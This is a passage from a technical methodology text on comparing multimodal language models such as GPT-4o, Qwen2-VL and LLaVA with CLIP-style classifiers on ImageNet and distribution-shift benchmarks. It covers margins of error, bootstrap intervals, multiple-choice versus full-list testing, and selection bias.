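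$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

and for a gap between two separate sets of images it is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n_{\text{original}}} + \frac{s(1-s)}{n_{\text{shift}}}}.$$

With all the images in both sets, GPT-4o's gap of 5.6 points on ImageNet-V2 has a margin of error of about 1.0 point. Nearly all of that margin comes from ImageNet-V2, which has only 10,000 images, so adding more original images would hardly reduce it. The gap of 9.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch has a margin of about 0.6 points. The half-point difference between the ImageNet-V2 gaps of GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL is too small to distinguish from sampling error unless a paired analysis narrows the margin considerably.

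Published intervals don't always include sampling error. Kisel and colleagues report 90.7% ± 0.2 points for GPT-4o with confusion-based distractors, but that interval appears to cover only variation between repeated runs. For a sample of 625 images, the 95% margin of sampling error at that accuracy is 2.3 points, more than ten times as large.

The smaller tests by Ramachandran and colleagues show how much scores can change. To save money, they ran the reasoning models o1 and o3 on subsets of 1,000 images, a size they chose to keep the ranking of the other models roughly the same. They also ran GPT-4o on these subsets.

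| | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, main test | 77.2% | 71.6% | 67.3% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o, subset | 76.7% | 72.1% | 66.1% | 86.2% |
| o1, subset | 77.9% | 70.5% | 65.5% | 85.3% |
| o3, subset | 78.0% | 74.1% | 69.1% | 87.2% |

A subset that preserves the ranking of models can still be far too small to measure an accuracy gap. GPT-4o's score on ImageNet-R differs by 1.8 points between the two tests, and its ImageNet-V2 gap shrinks from 5.6 points to 4.6. On the subsets, o1 loses 7.4 points on ImageNet-V2 and o3 loses 3.9. Each gap has a margin of error of almost 4 points, so the 3.5-point difference between the two models may not reflect a real difference in robustness.

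### A paired bootstrap

Comparing two models on the same images gives a smaller margin than these formulas suggest, because the models tend to find the same images hard. If a sample happens to contain many difficult sketches, both scores fall and the difference between them changes less. For two models on one set of $n$ images, the margin on the difference in accuracy is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d - \delta^2}{n}},$$

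where $d$ is the share of images that exactly one of the models gets right and $\delta$ is the difference between their accuracies. Suppose two models both score 70% on 10,000 images and exactly one is right on 20% of them. The margin is 0.9 points. Treating their results as independent would give 1.3.

A difference between two gaps involves four accuracies, and the easiest way to get its margin is a paired bootstrap, which imitates the drawing of new samples by resampling the images at hand:

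1. For every image in both sets, record whether model A was right and whether model B was right.
2. Draw images from the original set at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the set. Some images will appear several times and others not at all. Keep both models' results for every image drawn.
3. Do the same with the shift set.
4. Calculate both models' gaps on these samples and subtract one gap from the other.
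5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 about 10,000 times and sort the differences. The middle 95% of them form the interval.

If the interval excludes zero, sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The procedure uses the saved results for each image, so it requires no new requests to the models. It also works for relative losses and error ratios. For effective robustness, the evaluator should resample the images for all the models and refit the trend line each time, so that the interval reflects the uncertainty in the line.

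The bootstrap should resample images as a group when a model's results on them are related. ImageNet-Sketch contains flipped and rotated copies of some drawings, and a model that recognizes one copy will usually recognize the others, so treating the copies as separate drawings makes the confidence interval too narrow. Each ImageNet-C photograph appears under many corruptions and also in the original set, so the evaluator should resample photographs and include every version of each. When several images share a request, an error on one can lead to errors on the others, so the evaluator should resample whole requests.

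If a model samples its answers or the distractors are random, the evaluator can run the test several times and pick one run at random in each round of the bootstrap. The interval then reflects both the choice of images and the variation between runs. It doesn't account for systematic errors, such as wrong labels, a matching rule that treats sketches differently from the original images, or a 200-class list used for only one of the two image sets. These errors bias the measured gap even when there are enough images to make the interval very narrow.

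### What to report with a gap

Much of the uncertainty in the examples above comes from missing details, and most of these would fit in a short appendix. A report of a shift gap should state:

- The exact version of every model. "OpenCLIP H" scores 84.4% on ImageNet in the tests by Ramachandran and colleagues, while OpenCLIP H/14 scores 78.0% in *Reaching 80% Zero-Shot Accuracy with OpenCLIP*, so the two are almost certainly different checkpoints.
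- The number of images from each set and how the evaluator selected them.
- The class names that the model could choose from on each side, and which original photographs went into the subtraction.
- The full prompt, the decoding settings, the number of images per request and their order.
- For multiple choice, the number of options, the pool of distractors and the method of drawing them, preferably with the finished questions.
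- The matching rule, with the out-of-list rate or the hand-checked error rate for each set separately.
- The source of the labels, and whether an image could have more than one.
- How the evaluator resized or cropped the images.
- Both accuracies, next to any gap or ratio.
- A confidence interval for the gap, and whether it covers the sampling of images, repeated runs or both.
- For effective robustness, the models behind the trend line, their format and the fitted slope and intercept.

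Saved answers for each image are more useful than any item on this list. Other researchers can use them to restrict a full-list test of a contrastive classifier to 200 classes, apply a different matching rule or run the paired bootstrap themselves. But researchers can't use them to work out how a language model would have answered with a shorter list in its prompt, so the original experiment has to include the matched run on ordinary photographs.

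## Comparing multimodal language models with contrastive classifiers

In 2024, two teams compared multimodal language models with CLIP and came to opposite conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found GPT-4 Turbo far behind CLIP and concluded that multimodal language models are bad at image classification. Liu and colleagues then found that the best recent models had caught up. In 2026, Kisel and colleagues got a result in between. The table gives one ImageNet comparison from each study, in that order.

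| Multimodal language model | Contrastive classifier | Names to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, 60.6% | CLIP-L, 74.8% | 1,000 |
| Qwen2-VL, 97.4% | OpenAI CLIP, 96.3% | 26 |
| GPT-4o, 76.4% | SigLIP 2, 84.1% | 1,000 |

Liu and colleagues' main result is an average over ImageNet, ImageNet-V2, ObjectNet and Caltech101. Qwen2-VL scored 95.0%, about the same as the best contrastive classifiers, SigLIP (95.1%) and EVA-CLIP (95.0%), and higher than OpenAI's CLIP (93.0%).

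### Why the results differ

Both 2024 studies tested LLaVA-1.5-7B and OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L, and both found LLaVA-1.5 far behind. With 20 random classes to choose from, Zhang and colleagues measured 82.0% for LLaVA-1.5 and 97.5% for CLIP. With 26 classes, Liu and colleagues measured 76.3% and 96.3%. Liu's team reached a more favorable conclusion about multimodal models mainly because it also tested newer ones, including Qwen2-VL, which scored 21 points higher than LLaVA-1.5 on the same test.

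The number of candidates explains most of the remaining difference. In the 26-option test, an 8-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision was 3.7 points behind SigLIP. Kisel and colleagues tested a 72-billion-parameter version, which should be at least as good, but it trailed SigLIP by 20 points on open-ended questions and by 30 with the full list, even after remapping. Their use of different photographs is unlikely to account for a change this large.

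In both studies that used all 1,000 ImageNet names, the language model scored lower than the contrastive classifier, by 14.2 points in 2024 and 7.7 in 2026. Zhang's team had already given the full list to GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro before Kisel and colleagues ran the test they describe as the first. Both the language models and the classifiers improved between the two studies. GPT-4o's 76.4% is higher than CLIP-L's 74.8%, but the images differed because Kisel's team left out most of the wild animals. The gap also depends on which classifier is used. GPT-4 Turbo trailed EVA-G, a larger contrastive classifier, by 18.6 points. On Flowers102, however, GPT-4 Turbo beat CLIP-L, 79.9% to 76.0%.

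Prompt ensembling, in which CLIP averages over templates, can't explain the disagreement. Zhang's team used the single template "a photo of a" plus the class name because the language models also had only one prompt, while the other two teams averaged over templates. Averaging would probably have raised CLIP's score in Zhang's comparison and made the language models look even worse.

Labels account for a few points of the gap between the two kinds of model. With corrected labels, GPT-4o trails SigLIP 2 by 4.8 points instead of 7.7. When Zhang's team accepted any of ImageNet's synonyms for a class, such as "crampfish" for "electric ray", GPT-4 Turbo gained only 2.6 points on the open-ended question.

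### From 100 classes to two

Zhang and colleagues also varied the number of candidate classes. For each ImageNet photograph, they kept the correct class, drew the others at random, and tested LLaVA-1.5 and CLIP-L on sets of the same size. The table adds the standard correction for guessing.

| Classes | LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP-L | Difference | Difference, corrected for guessing | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
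| 100 | 46.6% | 92.7% | 46.1 | 46.6 | 7.3 |
| 20 | 82.0% | 97.5% | 15.5 | 16.3 | 7.2 |
| 5 | 92.3% | 99.2% | 6.9 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| 2 | 94.3% | 99.8% | 5.5 | 11.0 | 23.9 |

In percentage points, LLaVA-1.5 nearly catches up as the list gets shorter. Measured by error rates, it falls further behind, from about 7 times as many mistakes as CLIP-L to about 24 times as many. The correction for guessing gives a third picture, in which the difference shrinks down to five classes and then grows again. (It leaves the ratio unchanged, because it multiplies both error rates by the same factor.)

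The last ratio is sensitive to rounding because CLIP-L's error rate with two classes is only about 0.2%. The paper's main text gives a ratio of 23.9, while the appendix gives 28.5, calculated from the rounded figures. Even the lower value is more than three times the ratio for 100 classes.

This may be partly because some of LLaVA-1.5's mistakes have little to do with the other names on the list. Going from five classes to two removes three of the four distractors, which cuts CLIP-L's error rate by about two thirds but LLaVA-1.5's only from 7.7% to 5.7%. LLaVA-1.5 may be ranking the right class very low on some images, or giving replies that don't contain the exact class name, which this test counts as wrong. BLIP2-2.7B scored 14.3% with two classes, well below the 50% expected from random guessing, so it must often have failed to give either name in full. A test like this compares CLIP's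 ability to recognize images with a multimodal model's ability to both recognize images and follow instructions.

### Does a short list measure a different ability?

Liu and colleagues argue that matched conditions allow a direct comparison. Their CLIP-style models and language models chose among the same 26 names for each image, and grading a letter requires no judgment about wording. Qwen2-VL still led OpenAI's CLIP by one point when the 25 most similar names were used as distractors to make the choice harder.

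Kisel and colleagues argue in their supplement that multiple choice measures different capabilities, which makes it hard to compare language models with traditional vision models. They prefer having models choose from the full list of labels because classifiers normally do this task. Options in the prompt can also give a language model hints, which CLIP can't use.

There is a further reason to keep the two tests apart, and it would apply even if a language model scored names exactly as CLIP does. Let $r$ be the number of wrong classes that outscore the right one for an image. Then with random distractors and no ties,

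$$\text{error}_{1000} = P(r \geq 1), \qquad \text{error}_{2} = \frac{E[r]}{999}.$$

Testing with the full list of classes measures how often the right class ranks first, while the two-option test measures its average rank. CLIP-L's two-option error rate of about 0.24% means that, on average, about 2.4 wrong classes outscore the right one.

The two tests can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose model A puts the right class first for 60% of images and second for the rest, and model B puts it first for 80% and fifty-first for the rest.

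| | Full list | 26 random options |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 99.0% |
| Model B | 80% | 85.5% |

Model A makes many near misses, and random options forgive nearly all of them. Model B makes fewer mistakes but much worse ones.

Liu's team is right that giving both kinds of model the same 26 options makes the comparison fair, but as Kisel's team points out, the model that scores higher may not be the better 1,000-way classifier. Studies should run both the 26-option and the 1,000-way test if they have the resources, and those that can run only the multiple-choice test should report the result as multiple-choice accuracy.

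### The model's own encoder as a baseline

Most multimodal language models process images with an encoder taken from a contrastive classifier. Comparing a multimodal model with the classifier that supplied its encoder removes most of the difference in how the two process images. The remaining differences come from the connector that passes image features to the language model, the language model itself, its training, and the answer format.

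Kisel and colleagues list the encoder in each model, which allows three such comparisons on their ImageNet photographs. The language models' scores are for open-ended questions, which were the better format for the first two models and the only format available for PaliGemma 2.

| Language model | Accuracy | Matching classifier | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 68.7% | SigLIP 2 so400M | 83.3% | 14.6 |
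| LLaVA-OneVision | 62.0% | SigLIP so400M | 82.4% | 20.4 |
| PaliGemma 2 | 37.1% | SigLIP so400M | 82.4% | 45.3 |

All three open models do much worse than the classifier that supplied their encoder. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-4o's encoder, so its gap to SigLIP 2 can't be divided up in this way. The match is also inexact for LLaVA-OneVision, because its encoder was trained further with the rest of the model and no longer has SigLIP's weights.

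### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe tests whether a model's internal features still contain the information needed to name the object. Zhang and colleagues ran ImageNet's training images through LLaVA-1.5, averaged the last layer's vectors for each image and trained a linear classifier on them without changing the model. The table lists the classifier's accuracy on the validation images alongside other results for LLaVA-1.5-7B and its encoder, CLIP-L.

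| System | How it produces the label | Trained on ImageNet labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | Open-ended answer | no | 22.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Likelihood of each name, with guidance | no | 47.6% |
| CLIP-L | Nearest class name | no | 74.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Linear probe | yes | 77.1% |
| CLIP-L | Linear classifier | yes | 85.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained connector | Open-ended answer | yes | 85.7% |

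Only rows with the same entry in the third column are directly comparable. LLaVA-1.5's 77.1% comes from a linear probe trained on 1.28 million labeled photographs, and CLIP-L's 74.8% was measured without that training, so the two figures don't show that LLaVA-1.5 has better features. With the same training, CLIP-L reaches 85.2%, about 8 points higher than LLaVA-1.5, so some information is harder for a linear classifier to extract from LLaVA-1.5's last layer than from CLIP-L's features.

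That loss is small compared with the 29.5-point gap between the probe and LLaVA-1.5's best score without ImageNet training. Part of the gap comes from the probe's training, which raised CLIP-L's score by 10.4 points. If it raised LLaVA-1.5's score by about as much, the model loses the remaining 19 points or so in turning its features into a class name. This estimate is rough, partly because Zhang's team ran the likelihood test on only 1,000 images.

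The last row shows that generating text doesn't by itself prevent high accuracy. The team retrained only the connector on ImageNet and got 85.7% accuracy from ordinary text answers. BLIP2-2.7B, trained the same way, reached 88.0%, compared with 86.5% for a linear classifier on its own encoder.

None of these probes used shifted images. An evaluator could train a probe on photographs and test it on ImageNet-Sketch. If the probe lost no more accuracy than the encoder's linear classifier but the model's text answers lost more, the extra loss would probably come from how the model answers. The probe and the linear classifier need the same training, because learning from photographs alone may make any classifier worse at sketches. Probing requires access to the model's internal features, which rules out GPT-4o and other commercial models.

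### Swapping the encoder or the language model

Liu and colleagues trained four models with LLaVA-1.5's data and procedure, pairing each of two encoders with each of two language models. The table gives average accuracy on their four general datasets, with 26 options.

| | Vicuna language model | Qwen2 language model |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP encoder | 75.3% | 86.0% |
| SigLIP encoder | 78.8% | 91.3% |

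Replacing Vicuna with the newer Qwen2 adds 11 to 13 points, and replacing CLIP with SigLIP adds 4 to 5. At least on this test, then, a better language model improves image classification more than a better image encoder does.

Liu's team attributes the gain to Qwen2's wider knowledge of the things ImageNet classes refer to. To test this, they had a large multimodal model describe each photograph without naming the class, then gave Vicuna and Qwen2 only the text and asked which of 26 classes it described. Vicuna scored 70.7% and Qwen2 90.7%. This is good evidence that the language models differ in something other than vision, but it doesn't establish that the difference is knowledge. The test also required the models to answer with a letter from a list of 26, and Vicuna may be worse at that. Repeating the test with descriptions that include the class name would show how many mistakes come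 from the format alone.

### Equal effort on prompts

A comparison is also unfair if one side gets more tuning. Averaging over prompt templates is standard for CLIP and needs no labeled test images, so allowing it is reasonable. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to ask the question in several wordings and take the most common answer, which multiplies the computation required. Liu's team varied the wording between images but asked about each image only once.

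An easier solution is to report CLIP's accuracy both with one template and with the templates averaged. Both models should get the same class names, and the evaluator should try the same number of prompts for each on the same validation images. If the language model's answers are also matched to the nearest class name, choosing a text encoder for the matching counts as tuning too.

### Class names in the training data

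Researchers call CLIP and multimodal language models "zero-shot" classifiers when they have not trained on the benchmark's labeled images. But both learn from images and accompanying text, which may contain the class names.

Zhang and colleagues counted how often each ImageNet class name occurs in LLaVA-1.5's training data. The model's accuracy was 82.7% on classes with more than 10,000 occurrences and 3.0% on classes with fewer than ten. The rank correlation between frequency and accuracy was 0.76. The same counts had almost no correlation with CLIP-L's accuracy (−0.13), so the rare classes weren't simply harder to see. After the team trained LLaVA-1.5 on ImageNet, where all classes are about equally common, its correlation disappeared.

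The test used an open question and required the exact name, so it probably combines two effects of how often a name appears in training. A model that has rarely seen "borzoi" in training may not recognize one, or may recognize it but answer "dog". Also, the counts come from LLaVA-1.5's training data, so they don't show whether CLIP-L depends on how often a name occurs in its own, much larger collection of captions.

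Models can also learn to classify from captions that mention the class. Zhang's team fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on short captions such as "A guinea pig playing in the grass". Its accuracy on Stanford Cars rose from 0.0% to 85.4%, compared with 90.4% after training on plain labels. Removing labeled benchmarks from a model's training data would therefore leave most of this exposure in place.

Liu and colleagues tested exposure more directly by adding 49,000 food-related examples to LLaVA-1.5's training data. Accuracy on ImageNet's food classes rose by 6.1 points, but accuracy on the other classes rose by 3.3, so only about 3 points of the gain were specific to food. On ImageNet-V2, the gains were 5.7 and 3.3 points. GPT-4 had sorted the classes into food and non-food by name alone and counted "drumstick" and "wing" as food, though in ImageNet they are a percussion stick and part of an aircraft. Mistakes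 like these would make the food-specific effect look slightly smaller than it is.

The two teams report conflicting results from adding ImageNet itself to the training data. In Zhang's experiment, mixing it into LLaVA-1.5's usual training data raised ImageNet accuracy from 22.8% to 84.4%. When Liu's team added ImageNet, the average on their general datasets fell from 75.3% to 68.6%, which they attributed to overfitting. The conflict may come from the tests. Zhang's model was tested on the same open question used in its training, while Liu's had to answer multiple-choice questions by letter, and training on more than a million examples answered with only a class name could have made it worse at that.

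For a shift set, exposure to the image style matters as well as exposure to the class names. A model trained on thousands of captioned sketches may have a small gap on ImageNet-Sketch because the style is already familiar. That familiarity is still useful, but the small gap isn't evidence that the model handles unfamiliar images well. "Not trained on the benchmark's labels, as far as anyone has disclosed" would be more accurate than "zero-shot".

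### Images chosen because CLIP failed on them

*How Well Does GPT-4V(ision) Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* (Han, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compares CLIP with GPT-4V, the first version of GPT-4 that accepted images. The datasets include PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes, and DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles. GPT-4V got the full list of class names in the prompt. The CLIP model was ViT-B/16, which is much smaller than CLIP-L.

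For each dataset, they took random images from every class and style, first 180 and later 1,800. They also collected up to 180 images that CLIP had misclassified, to see how GPT-4V would handle them. CLIP therefore scores 0% on this second sample.

On PACS, GPT-4V beats CLIP by 0.8 points in the larger random sample and by 73 points on images that CLIP misclassified. Han and colleagues cite the second result as evidence that GPT-4V is robust. But two equally accurate models that make different mistakes would also show a large gap on images chosen because one of them failed, and choosing images that GPT-4V misclassified would put CLIP ahead.

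Their figures allow an estimate of that reverse test. Let $c$ and $g$ be the accuracies of CLIP and GPT-4V on random images, and $u$ GPT-4V's accuracy on CLIP's failures. Both models are wrong on a share $(1-c)(1-u)$ of all images. Dividing by GPT-4V's error rate gives the share of its failures that CLIP also gets wrong, so CLIP's accuracy on GPT-4V's failures is

$$v = 1 - \frac{(1-c)(1-u)}{1-g}.$$

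This assumes that the collected failures are typical of CLIP's failures in general. The table uses the samples of 1,800.

| Dataset | CLIP, random images | GPT-4V, random images | GPT-4V on CLIP's failures | CLIP on GPT-4V's failures (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 96.1% | 96.9% | 73.2% | 66% |
| VLCS | 80.8% | 80.9% | 65.1% | 65% |
| Office-Home | 77.8% | 88.9% | 77.4% | 55% |
| DomainNet | 58.2% | 68.0% | 52.3% | 38% |
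| TerraIncognita | 21.4% | 45.9% | 41.1% | 14% |

On PACS and VLCS, each model would correctly classify about two thirds of the images the other gets wrong, so the failure sample is not evidence that GPT-4V is better. GPT-4V does have an advantage on the last three datasets, but the random samples already show this.

On the VLCS random sample, the paper reports 88.8% for GPT-4V, but its count of 1,455 correct answers out of 1,799 gives the 80.9% in the table. GPT-4V's 79.7% on the smaller random sample supports the lower figure. On the DomainNet random sample, 90 of GPT-4V's 1,800 queries failed, and Han's team excluded them. Counting them as wrong would lower GPT-4V's accuracy to 64.6% and its lead over CLIP from 9.8 points to 6.4.

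The selection may also be unfair to models related to CLIP. LLaVA-1.5 uses a CLIP encoder, and on Office-Home its accuracy falls from 70.3% on random images to 40.6% on images CLIP misclassifies, while GPT-4V's falls from 88.9% to 77.4%. LLaVA-1.5 may fail on the same images as CLIP because of the encoder, or it may just be a weaker model that loses more accuracy on difficult images. Kisel and colleagues found that language models and vision models tend to succeed and fail on different classes, which suggests that selecting CLIP's failures also disadvantages other contrastive classifiers. ImageNet-D has the same problem because it also selects images with CLIP, but ImageNet-A's ResNet-50 filter doesn't favor language models or contrastive classifiers as directly.

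An evaluator who wants hard images can keep every image that at least one of the two models gets wrong. This removes only images that both get right, so the more accurate model stays ahead and the difference in accuracy grows by a known factor. If 20% of the images remain, a difference of 2 percentage points becomes 10. The evaluator can also select images using a third model unrelated to either.

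### Accuracy, rank order and shift gaps

Absolute accuracies can be compared when both models choose from the same names and the matching rule accepts correct answers that are phrased differently. GPT-4o appears to be less accurate than contrastive classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Ramachandran and colleagues found it 7.2 points behind OpenCLIP H, and Kisel and colleagues found it 7.7 points behind SigLIP 2. The gaps are similar even though the two teams used different prompts, batch sizes and classifiers. Neither figure should be applied to newer models, because both studies tested GPT-4o, which dates from 2024.

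When a language model and a classifier are unrelated, as Qwen2-VL and OpenAI's CLIP are, which one scores higher depends on the format. The ranking is more stable when a language model is compared with the classifier that supplied its encoder. On ImageNet, that classifier scores higher both with 26 options and with all 1,000 classes, though with 26 options Qwen2-VL is only 0.2 points behind DFN-CLIP, the source of its encoder.

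The ranking of language models and contrastive classifiers can change on shifted images. In the 26-option test by Liu and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision scored 88.0% on ObjectNet and SigLIP scored 85.7%, while Qwen2-VL scored 86.9% and DFN-CLIP 83.3%. The next table shows the drop in accuracy from ImageNet to ObjectNet, as an absolute gap and as an error ratio, for five language models and the classifiers that match their encoders.

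| Language model | Matching classifier | Gap, language model | Gap, classifier | Error ratio, language model | Error ratio, classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | SigLIP | 6.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 6.2 |
| Qwen2-VL | DFN-CLIP | 10.5 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.6 | SigLIP | 14.5 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| MiniCPM-V 2.5 | SigLIP | 17.8 | 12.0 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | OpenAI CLIP | 18.2 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 4.9 |

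All five language models look more robust than their matching classifiers by error ratio, but only LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL also do by absolute gap. The evidence of an advantage on ObjectNet is therefore stronger for these two. The three models with SigLIP encoders have gaps from 6.0 to 17.8 points, so the original encoder alone doesn't determine how much accuracy a language model loses.

There is less evidence on how the models handle shifted images when they choose from the full list of labels. In Ramachandran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o lost slightly less accuracy than OpenCLIP H on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch but was still less accurate on both. Effective robustness would account for their different starting accuracies, but calculating it requires a trend line, and one contrastive classifier isn't enough to fit one.
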